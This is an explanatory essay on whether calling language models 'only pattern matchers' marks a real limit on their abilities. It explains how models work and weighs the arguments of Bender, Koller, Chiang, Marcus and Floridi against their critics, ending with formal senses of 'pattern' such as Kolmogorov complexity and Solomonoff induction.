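# Is "only pattern matching" a real limit on what language models can do?

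## How language models work and who says they only match patterns

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The pattern-matching objection is the argument that language models only detect statistical patterns in data and therefore cannot have some ability, such as reasoning, arithmetic or understanding. Its present form dates from around 2020. Linguists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and a science fiction writer have made this argument, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Language models have changed a good deal since the first of these critics wrote.

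### One sentence through a model

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "The first person to walk on the Moon was", borrowed from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each of these nine words would probably be one token. The model holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain a hundred thousand tokens or more. The text would then enter the model as nine lists, together with information about their order.

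The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer computes new numbers and adds them to the lists. Researchers call the numbers computed during a run activations. A representation is the list of activations the model uses to encode a word, thing or situation. The model's weights are the numbers set during training, and unlike activations, they don't change with the input.

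Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. At the word "was", one head might draw mostly on "Moon" and another on "first". A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It might turn a combination of "first", "walk" and "Moon" into numbers that favor a particular astronaut.

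After the last layer, the model converts the list at "was" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Neil" should get a high probability. The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, which yields "Armstrong". The program can always pick the most probable token, but it usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

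The weights start out random. During training, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and check, at each position, what probability p it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is −log p. If the model gave "Neil" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61; at 0.8 it would be about 0.22. An algorithm works out how to change each weight slightly to lower the penalty, makes those changes, and moves on to more text.

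This procedure does not specify how the model should arrive at good predictions. Memorizing sentences lowers the penalty, and so does computing the answer with a general rule. Floridi and colleagues write that the model outputs "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common completion in its training data. For a famous sentence, this is a fair summary of what training rewards. It is a weaker account of what the layers do, because most sentences people type have not appeared before and so have no most common completion. Much of the dispute over pattern matching is about this difference between what training rewards and how the model makes its predictions.

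### From text predictor to chatbot

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, separates the "bare-bones" model from the systems that people build around it. The bare-bones model is a function that only maps tokens to a probability distribution. A chatbot adds an inner loop that samples one token after another and an outer loop that alternates between the user and the reply. More elaborate systems accept images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot. People ordinarily call all of these "language models", which can mislead them when they draw conclusions about the most elaborate system from the simplest one.

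The weights also change after the first round of training. A model trained only on next-token prediction may continue a question with more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers therefore train it on example dialogues and then with reinforcement learning. The model generates whole answers, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. After this training, the model's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how a text on the web would continue.

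Reinforcement also teaches models to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. Every token a model writes becomes input for the next one, so it can write down a partial result and use it later. To multiply 47 by 36, it can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 1,692. Without these steps, it would have to begin the answer after a single pass through its layers. Floridi and colleagues discuss the earlier discovery that the prompt "let's think step by step" raises accuracy. They argue that the prompt produces no real deduction and only triggers output that mimics how people set out their reasoning. That may well explain why the prompt worked on models that nobody had trained for it. The extra passes and stored partial results help whether or not the model is really deducing anything.

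### Activation patching and ablation

Researchers can seldom tell from a model's outputs alone how it produced them, so they change parts of its internal computation and observe the effect. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy activations from one run into the other. Suppose the first input is "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which should lead to "Neil", and the second is "The first person to fly into outer space was", which should lead to "Yuri". In one layer of the second run, a researcher replaces the activations at "space" with those at "Moon" from the same layer of the first run. If the answer switches from "Yuri" to "Neil", the copied activations carry information that helps to cause the answer. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is at each stage. Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher disables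 a part of the model, such as one attention head, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and then checks which abilities get worse. If the model stops naming astronauts correctly but still writes grammatical English, it needed that head to name astronauts but not to write grammatically.

Both methods have known weaknesses. Ablating a part can put the model in a state that no ordinary input would produce. Other parts can also sometimes take over the missing part's work, which makes it look less important than it is. A successful patch shows that some activations matter for a given pair of sentences, but researchers need to test many more pairs to establish what those activations represent. Still, both methods are causal experiments, and they can test claims about what happens inside a model in a way that a transcript of its answers cannot.

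### Who makes the objection

The best-known version of the claim that language models only match patterns comes from the computational linguist Emily Bender. In 2020, in what the journalist Elizabeth Weil calls "the octopus paper", Bender and Alexander Koller argued that form without meaning is not enough to learn a language. Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The paper is mostly about other issues, including biased training data and environmental costs, but it also defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, "without any reference to meaning".

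Bender and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that models of that generation did well on language tests partly by exploiting accidental cues, as other researchers showed by removing the cues. The second is that a language pairs form with meaning, and the training data contain "only form". From this they conclude that generated text rests on neither communicative intent nor "any model of the world", since the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That reason is relevant to intent, but it does much less to rule out a model of the world, which is a claim about activations that patching could test. The image of stitching also fits older n-gram models better, which predict each word from the preceding few, usually five or fewer. Bender and colleagues describe these models themselves and note that newer ones capture much larger windows of text.

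In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compares ChatGPT to a compressed copy of the web. He asks the reader to imagine squeezing all the web's text into one percent of the space it needs. The exact words would be lost, so a program would have to reconstruct passages from stored regularities, much as an image program fills in a lost pixel by averaging its neighbors. On this view, made-up facts are compression artifacts, and ChatGPT seems to understand the text because it paraphrases instead of quoting.

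Chiang grants that the best way to compress a million sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. He argues that GPT-3, a model from 2020, had not done so. It almost always got two-digit sums right, but its accuracy fell to ten percent with five digits, apparently because it did not carry the one. It was also not reciting stored answers, since few web pages contain "245 + 821". This evidence, which concerned only one model, pointed to something between lookup (retrieving a stored text or a near copy of it) and a general procedure. Current models add five-digit numbers without difficulty. Chiang also said he would drop the analogy if models produced text as good as the text they were trained on, and that a company's willingness to train new models on such output would be a sign of its quality. Developers now routinely train on model-written text, so that sign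 is present, though the full condition may not be met.

Others have compared language models to reference collections. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier described them in 2023 as Wikipedia "mashed together with statistics", and Henry Farrell and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that they are cultural technologies, closer to a card catalog than to an intelligence. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas cite both comparisons in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) and reply that Wikipedia cannot translate a text or diagnose a patient. They replaced the content words of passages with nonsense words and found that models could often recover the gist, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". They accept that this is pattern matching but don't think the term implies a low limit on what models can do.

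The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued mainly from the failures of language models. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses MathGLM, which its developers trained on 50 million records of arithmetic and presented as able to multiply large numbers. Marcus replied that a 70 percent success rate is no good for multiplication, where there is "no partial credit for coming close". He thinks no amount of data would give such models a true understanding of multiplication. In a much-discussed 2025 paper, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that models with long chains of thought also failed on puzzles beyond a certain size.

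By November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" and pointed to the months of expert guidance behind it. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. His doubt here was about AI's autonomy rather than its ability to do tasks like long multiplication.

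The objection still has defenders, and some now state it more carefully. Floridi and colleagues apply it only to text-only models that work by completing tokens, and only to abduction. Abduction is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. They argue that such models have a stochastic core and only appear to perform abduction. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute restated a milder version in August 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents her position as being that AI does not "think" or "reason" like humans, and is an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. Mitchell therefore uses the word "intelligence", which Bender avoids. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing these systems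 by their function and dropping metaphors about cognition. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, classes language models among "synthetic media generating machines".

Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, called the parrot "an increasingly contested analogy" in October and read the original passage closely. Timnit Gebru, who wrote the 2021 paper with Bender, was still pressing her criticism in November. In an interview with the journalist Gil Duran, she described telling the press that "magical machine gods don't exist". Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduces the interview by crediting the 2021 paper with exposing what chatbots actually are.

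### Performance, process and understanding

These people deny different things. Sometimes they deny that any system of this kind will multiply reliably, or prove a major theorem without a mathematician to guide it. Such a claim can turn out to be plainly false, and the evidence from GPT-3's arithmetic is already out of date.

Other critics deny that models carry out a particular inner process. Floridi and colleagues accept that models score near human level on tests of choosing the best explanation, but deny that the models perform any abduction. Bender and colleagues likewise conceded the scores when they wrote of models that "cheat" their way through language tests. These claims imply a limit on performance only if the process models do use fails on some stated kind of input. Whether it does affects what people can trust a model with and how closely they need to supervise it.

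The dispute is also about understanding, and with it consciousness. *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a Computer History Museum debate between Bender and the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, was about whether chatbots really understand or are a mass of calculations that "simulates true understanding". No test score could settle the question in that form, because a good enough simulation would pass every test. Shanahan prefers to ask when a word is appropriate. The word "belief" fits a simple chatbot poorly, because the chatbot cannot walk over to a pot and check whether it is full of water. The word fits a system with a camera and a robot body better. He rejects the reading of his earlier work that treats a chatbot as "just" a next-token predictor.

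The three denials are easy to confuse. Within a few paragraphs, Chiang moves from ChatGPT's failures at arithmetic to the "illusion" that it understands what it paraphrases, but a reader can accept the first point without accepting the second. The main subjects here are performance and inner process, because experiments can provide evidence about both. Understanding comes up where an argument for a limit depends on it.

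## The objection laid out premise by premise

In full, the pattern-matching objection is a short argument:

1. A language model only matches patterns.
2. Whatever only matches patterns cannot do X.
3. So a language model cannot do X.

X stands for the ability in dispute, such as long addition, medical diagnosis or knowing what a word means. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. But people who make the objection seldom state premise 2, which is usually the doubtful one. For example, when a chatbot gives a correct diagnosis, someone may say that it only matched patterns, leaving the listener to supply the claim that diagnosis takes something more.

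The word "only" in premise 1 has to exclude something, because people also match patterns when they recognize a face or finish a proverb, and nobody concludes that they cannot add. It might exclude any other kind of basic step, meaning that everything inside the model is arithmetic with weights that training has fitted to text. In that sense, premise 1 is true. Or it might exclude any more informative description of what those steps amount to, so that nobody could truthfully describe the model as carrying the one or comparing two diagnoses. Premise 2 is plausible only with this stronger meaning, and the way developers build a model does not show that premise 1 is true in that sense.

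"Pattern" causes a similar problem, because it can mean anything from a stored string of words to any regularity at all. Suppose X is adding two ten-digit numbers. There are about 81 billion billion pairs of such numbers, and models are trained on trillions of tokens, so no model can have stored more than a tiny share of the sums. If a pattern is a stored string, premise 2 is true for this X, but premise 1 is false of any model that gets randomly chosen sums right. If the rule for carrying digits also counts as a pattern, those correct sums no longer count against premise 1, but premise 2 is false, because people add by following that rule. The argument looks convincing when someone uses the wide sense to defend premise 1 and the narrow sense to defend premise 2. An objector can avoid this by finding a single sense that makes both premises true. There may well be one for some abilities, such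 as a rule of thumb that works on common cases and fails on rare ones, but the objector then has to show that models rely on it.

### The Redescription Fallacy

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the step from premise 1 straight to the conclusion the Redescription Fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can also be described in plainer terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner write that the argument works only with evidence that a system fitting that description is inherently unable to model the capacity.

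The easiest way to check this step is to apply it to other things. It would imply that a brain cannot do arithmetic because it only passes ions across membranes, and that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers that strike strings (the piano example is Millière and Buckner's). Both premises are roughly true, but both conclusions are false. "Passing ions" describes what the parts do but leaves out how they are arranged, which the ability depends on.

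A phrasebook only holds stored sentences, so it cannot translate a sentence its compilers left out. Here the conclusion does follow, because "only holds stored sentences" describes the whole procedure. "Only multiplies matrices" is like the remark about ions, and "only does lookup" is like the remark about the phrasebook. "Only matches patterns" could be either, so a listener has to ask which the speaker means.

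Millière and Buckner take seriously the possibility that language models only look up stored answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that converses as well as an adult because a huge team of programmers has stored a good reply to anything a judge might ask. Most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent. Block stipulated that the stored replies cover every question, so conversation alone would never reveal how the machine works, but a real Blockhead would have a limited store and would fail on questions outside it. Neural networks can memorize the answers to millions of examples that researchers have labeled at random, where there is no principle to find.

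Millière and Buckner therefore treat Blockhead as a null hypothesis, the explanation to keep until evidence refutes it, and argue that the evidence does refute it. They add that knowing a model's architecture, size, training objective and training data is often not enough to settle such questions. Researchers also need to study its behavior and its internal computations.

Exposing the fallacy removes a bad reason for denying that a model has an ability, but gives no reason to think the model has it. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject much the same argument, which they call the "Just an X" fallacy. They also claim that ChatGPT and similar models have understanding, beliefs and intentions. Their evidence for this is what the models visibly do, such as answering questions, and the claim should be judged on that evidence.

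### "Just a next-token predictor"

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, borrow the word "justaism" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They use it for confident claims that a model is "just" something simple that don't explain what the model therefore lacks.

Hussain and colleagues mainly target the claim "it's just a next-token predictor". They joke that, by the same reasoning, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected them for reproductive success. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a simple objective must produce a simple system. It does not show that training on text has produced anything like human cognition, and Hussain and colleagues accept that the environments in which humans evolved may have been richer than text from the web. They also note that the claim is often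 false even as a description of training, because training no longer stops at next-token prediction.

Hussain and colleagues also criticize the objection "it's just a machine". In its strongest form, this objection defines cognition as human, which rules machines out but doesn't help anyone predict which questions a machine will get wrong. They compare it with the old refusal to ascribe emotion or self-awareness to animals, which many researchers gave up because the wider concepts proved useful. A milder form of the objection is that we need strong evidence before crediting a machine with thought, since people have long read minds into very simple programs. That is reasonable, though people also err in the other direction and often prefer a human adviser to an algorithm that does at least as well.

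Hussain and colleagues deal only briefly with the claim that models merely reproduce what they have memorized. They ask its defenders to show how much a model relies on memory, and to explain why relying on memory would rule out cognition when people also do so in reasoning tests. The first question matters more in a dispute about performance, because a model that relies heavily on memory is likely to fail on unfamiliar problems. Their criticism does not address the strongest versions of the objection, which come from researchers who document particular deficits and theorists who argue from the difference between form and meaning.

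### Arguing from fragile performance and from training

Some objectors do offer reasons. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two strategies for debunking the idea that models have mental capacities.

The robustness strategy starts from fragile performance. A student might do well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would suspect that the student had memorized reused questions. Likewise, a model with a certain ability should succeed on every type of task for which that ability is enough. When a model fails on one such task, the ability becomes a less likely explanation of its successes elsewhere.

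Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but describe several ways it can go wrong. A failure may have another cause. For example, a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", in which case the problem lies more in how it receives the word than in how it counts. It is also hard to say how far a new test must differ from the training examples before success on it means much, or how closely an ability must resemble the human one. These are good reasons to distrust a single failure, but they have less force against a run of failures that fits a suspected shortcut. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that a sufficiently bad pattern of errors would be strong evidence.

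The etiological strategy starts from how the behavior came about. An objector might argue that training on text explains why a model solves a logic puzzle, so we don't need to suppose that it reasons. This argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one about training is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both conditions. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so a model could predict the next token by doing arithmetic. And the explanation "it predicts the next token" fits every possible output, right or wrong, so we can't use it to predict any particular error.

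An objector might reply that if a model only matches patterns, its performance should be fragile. But that prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial cues, which next-token training allows but does not require. This kind of argument is stronger when applied to consciousness. If the training text is full of people describing their pain, that may be enough to explain why a model produces similar descriptions.

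Some etiological arguments go further and try to rule out an ability, for example by claiming that models cannot understand because nobody shared thoughts with them during training. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn from people's text and ratings to represent what they intend, and that cognitive science has not settled which histories understanding requires. They start with a presumption in favor of ascribing minds to things that behave as if they had them, which a skeptic need not share, but their point about forecasting errors does not depend on that presumption.

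### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), state and argue for a version of premise 2 in which X is learning meaning. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can convey. For example, "Open the window!" might be paired with the wish that the listener open the window behind them. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Listeners do this using the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses, and their guesses about the speaker and the situation.

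A system that learns only by predicting text is given many expressions and no intents. To learn which expressions go with which intents, it would need some evidence about both. Someone with a directory that lists only names could not learn telephone numbers from it, for the same reason. The argument concludes that the system cannot learn M, however much text it is given.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time, it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

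Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it. O doesn't know which objects "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it can't build one and falls back on the kind of praise B used to send. A may accept this, but only because A supplies all the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if A survived long enough. Bender and Koller conclude that O's use of language must eventually diverge from that of someone who knows what the words refer to.

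Bender and Koller give two more examples. In the first, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but without any of the programs' inputs and outputs. It is then asked to execute a program. In the second, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on unlabeled photos, then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller grant that both tests are unfair, and they want the reader to notice that this is because the training data lack what the tests require.

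This is a much better argument than a remark about next-token prediction, and it yields predictions. But it covers only systems that learn by predicting strings. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from photos paired with text, or from dialogues with signs of whether they succeeded. Many of today's chatbots accept images, and their training goes beyond predicting text, so the impossibility claim does not directly apply to them.

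Ordinary text also contains more than the argument assumes. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which record what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that these could help, but think a developer would first have to equip the learner to recognize and interpret them. That step seems unnecessary. If a test records that the square of 7 should be 49, a model lowers its training penalty by predicting 49, and across enough tests the reliable way to predict the results is to work out the squares.

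The bear example is also weaker than it looks. A is asking for words, and useful words about sticks depend on facts that people have written down many times, such as how to sharpen one or lash it to another. O lacked these facts because it had listened to only two islanders. Bender and Koller answer that more text would not help, because people keep forming new intents and O would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. That follows only if O works by lookup, because someone who knows how sticks behave does not need a stored reply for each emergency.

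### Replies about reference and grounding

The directory is a misleading comparison if text carries traces of the things it is about, and Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that it does. They hold that a word gets much of its meaning from its conceptual role, which is how its concept relates to others. A postage stamp is roughly something that people buy and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. A glass stamp, or one larger than a house, would still be a stamp, so familiarity with ordinary stamps cannot determine the concept. "Justice" has no object to point at. Since the relations between concepts influence what people write, a learner may be able to recover them from text, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement.

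Piantadosi and Hill accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that reference determines meaning. This is not entirely fair, because the communicative intents in Bender and Koller's account can concern bank accounts or purely hypothetical worlds. Piantadosi and Hill's claim that a model can recover the relations between concepts from text is a stronger objection. They cite experiments in which a model trained only on text recovered key parts of the geometry of color, and in which models needed only a few grounded examples to match their concepts to things in the world. A few examples would not be enough to complete a telephone directory, because knowing three numbers doesn't help anyone work out a fourth. Their theory also implies that researchers can't determine what a model means by a word from its architecture or training data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

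*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that even a theory that derives meaning from inference needs some contact with the world, as when someone points and says "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill partly agree. They accept that the octopus they discuss doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but they count appearance as one part of the concept among many.

Another reply accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that reference requires experience. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell a sentence naming the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The tracks don't refer to anyone. Suppose, by contrast, that Luke reads in an article that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and repeats this in a text message. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke's message is a false claim about Peano,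 even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. The name must therefore refer through its history, a chain of speakers that leads from Luke back to Peano. Philosophers call this view externalism.

A model's training text has the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude only that a model's lack of experience doesn't prevent its words from referring. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, and whether it has even the minimal, implicit intention to use "Peano" as others do.

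Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make a related argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), about how a model's lists of numbers could be about anything. They argue that causal and historical links can connect a model's representations to the world, and they emphasize training with human feedback. Raters judge answers partly by whether they are true, so the world has some influence on which representations remain after training. O, by contrast, learned without anyone correcting its replies.

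Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, side with the skeptics. They argue that a sentence has a definite meaning on a given occasion only because of what the speaker intends. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, believing it to be the animal, while everyone else can see that it is sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, which suggests that "bat" meant the animal, as Sita intended, even though her listeners reasonably took it to mean the equipment. Deferring to how other speakers use "bat" does little to settle its meaning, because they use it both ways. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that models have no such intentions, and conclude that model outputs are literally meaningless.

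The claim about intentions is open to challenge. Piantadosi and Hill, for instance, think large models probably carry out an implicit kind of planning. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can use these outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. So if the claim is true, a doctor could still learn the right diagnosis from a meaningless sentence.

Researchers remain divided on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that it could, in some nontrivial sense.

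### Is statistical inference still inference?

Floridi and colleagues apply the objection to inference. When people see smoke, they infer a real fire. A model, they argue, predicts the word "fire" because "smoke" and "fire" so often occur together as effect and cause. It can generate possible explanations, but it does not check them against the world on its own.

The word "statistical" cannot carry this argument alone, because reasoning from an effect to a likely cause can itself be statistical. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

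P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

Suppose the lawn is wet and the street is dry. Rain has a prior probability of 0.3 and a sprinkler 0.1, and the probability of this evidence is 0.05 given rain and 0.8 given a sprinkler. Multiplying these gives 0.015 for rain and 0.08 for the sprinkler, so the sprinkler is more than five times as likely. Floridi and colleagues accept that a program that makes such calculations about medical symptoms is effectively inferring the best explanation. Their complaint must therefore be that language models compute the probabilities of words and not of causes. But a model might estimate the next word by first estimating the cause. Activation patching can help to test whether its representations work this way.

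These premises lead to predictions that anyone could check against a model's answers. A model that has learned the template of a problem may fail when the format changes slightly, even though a person would adapt. A model will also tend to offer an explanation when the evidence supports none, because its training text contains so many confident explanations.

Yet Floridi and colleagues defend their main claim in a way that lets no success count as evidence that a model makes inferences. When a model outscores people on a reasoning test, they suggest that its training data contained many similar examples. When newer models give better explanations, they regard the improvement as closer imitation of human language. If developers added a component for abduction, Floridi and colleagues would take this as confirmation that the original model lacked it.

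### Which versions predict a failure

Anyone who holds that models add by recalling stored sums must expect them to make errors on sums nobody has written down. Bender and Koller must likewise expect text-only systems to fail when a task depends on connecting words to things, and Floridi and colleagues must expect failures when the format is altered. Reliable success on suitable new problems, rather than one lucky answer, would refute any of these views.

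Other versions of the objection can't be used to predict a model's mistakes. A model would produce exactly the same answers whether or not "Peano" in its output referred to Peano. The same is true of the claims that its outputs are meaningless, that it is just a machine and that it just predicts the next token. Some of these claims may be correct, and they may matter for whether a chatbot can assert or promise anything.

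A version of the objection that predicts failures can also be revised until it no longer does. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They accept that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, their conclusion that form alone cannot teach meaning would seem to be contradicted. They reply that accurate translation might then not require understanding either language. This reply saves the conclusion by removing translation from the tasks that require meaning. Someone could say the same about executing Java or advising A on the bear, and after enough of these replies the argument would no longer predict any failures.

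## What "pattern" can mean, from stored text to any regularity

People who call language models pattern matchers use "pattern" in at least five senses. From narrowest to broadest, a pattern can be a stored piece of text, a count of word sequences, a resemblance to known examples, a template with open slots, or any regularity that makes data shorter to describe. The limits on a system that only matches patterns depend on which sense is meant, and under the broadest sense there are almost none.

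The meaning of "matching" changes too. When a pattern is stored text, matching means comparing an input with the entries in a list. In the broadest sense, a system matches a pattern whenever its output follows a rule, so a pocket calculator matches the pattern of addition.

### Stored text and word counts

A lookup system stores the line "47 + 36 = 83" and retrieves it when someone types "47 + 36". It can answer only the sums it has stored.

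An n-gram model stores counts instead. To predict the fourth word of a sequence, it divides the number of times all four words occurred together in its training text by the number of times the first three did. Suppose "to the cabinet" occurred 40 times, followed by "is" 30 times and "are" 10 times. The model then gives "is" a probability of 0.75, which is a mistake if the sentence began "The keys to the cabinet", an example from *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026). The verb must agree with "keys", which lies outside the model's four-word window. A five-word window would include "keys" here, but not in "the keys to the cabinet in the hall". Widening the window soon stops helping, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, and nearly all of them have a count of zero. An n-gram model therefore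 fails when one word depends on another far away.

Neural networks trained on text don't have this limit. Futrell and Mahowald report that the 2019 model GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in all but a few comparisons of this kind. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky observed that probably neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred in English, and concluded that "any statistical model for grammaticalness" would rule out both on the same grounds. That is true of a model that only counts exact sequences, but Chomsky applied it to statistical models in general.

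### Similar examples and templates with slots

A system can also answer a new question by giving the answer to the most similar question it has seen. This often works, but it fails when a small change in the question reverses the answer. For example, the system would say that 4,736 is not even, because the nearest numbers, 4,735 and 4,737, are both odd.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, describe a subtler version, in which the whole content of a problem influences the answer. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali, and the same is true of a painting. But "Chicago" suggests the outdoors and fixed compass directions, while "painting" suggests a room, where people seldom think about north. The model gemma-4-12b favored the wrong answer more strongly for nearby objects such as paintings than for distant cities. Studdiford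 and Lupyan expect a pattern matcher to have only partial role-filler independence, cognitive scientists' term for a rule working the same way whatever it is about. They argue that people's everyday reasoning is similar. This kind of pattern matching should lead to more errors when familiar logic comes with unfamiliar content, but it doesn't make any task impossible.

Templates depend less on the particular words in them. The linguist Adele Goldberg argued in 1995 that speakers learn a large stock of constructions, from fixed idioms to very general sentence forms. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give the example "to jog ___ memory", where the blank can be "her" or "Bill's" but not "envelope's". A more general construction has slots for a subject, a verb and two objects, as in "Lisa bought Mary a book". A template can also give a word a new meaning, so "He sneezed the napkin off the table" makes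 sense even to someone who has never heard "sneeze" used with an object.

A system with only templates fails on problems that fit none of them, but a few templates can handle many problems. Column addition needs 200, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. Given 7, 5 and a carry of 1, for instance, the system writes 3 and carries 1. If it can keep applying these templates and passing the carry along, it can add numbers of any length. Its limit then depends mostly on how many times it can apply one template to the result of another. Some theorists define pattern matching by coverage, the set of inputs a learner can reach by swapping fragments that had the same effect in its training examples. This definition lets them prove limits on what such a learner can do.

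### Any regularity that shortens a description

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) proposed the broadest sense, in which data have a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones along each row. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender could instead transmit the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" and list any dots that break it. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so twenty exceptions would add about 200 bits. The message would still be far shorter than 900 bits, though with enough exceptions the rule would save nothing.

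Computer scientists make this exact with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on some fixed computer. A million 1s in a row have a very low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million. Dennett points out that the "random" numbers a computer generates usually come from a short subroutine, so in this sense they have a pattern even though they look like noise. So do the digits of π and the results of every possible addition.

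*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) accepts the link between patterns and compression but disputes Dennett's use of it to explain why simple scientific models work. Futrell and Mahowald applied Dennett's idea to language models in an article. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), the reply to commentaries on that article, adds that a pattern can be real and explanatory without corresponding neatly to any single mechanism. For example, a model's answers might follow the rules of addition even if no single part of the network does the adding.

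### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff designed a predictor that searches for patterns in this broadest sense. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains how it works. The predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. The probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs p whose output begins with x:

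M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

To find the probability that a certain symbol comes next, the predictor divides M of the extended sequence by M(x). Infinitely many programs always fit the data, but suppose for simplicity that only two do, one 10 bits long and the other 13, and that they disagree about the next symbol. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the symbol it predicts gets a probability of 8/9. If the other symbol appears, it rules out the shorter program, and the predictor then relies on the longer one.

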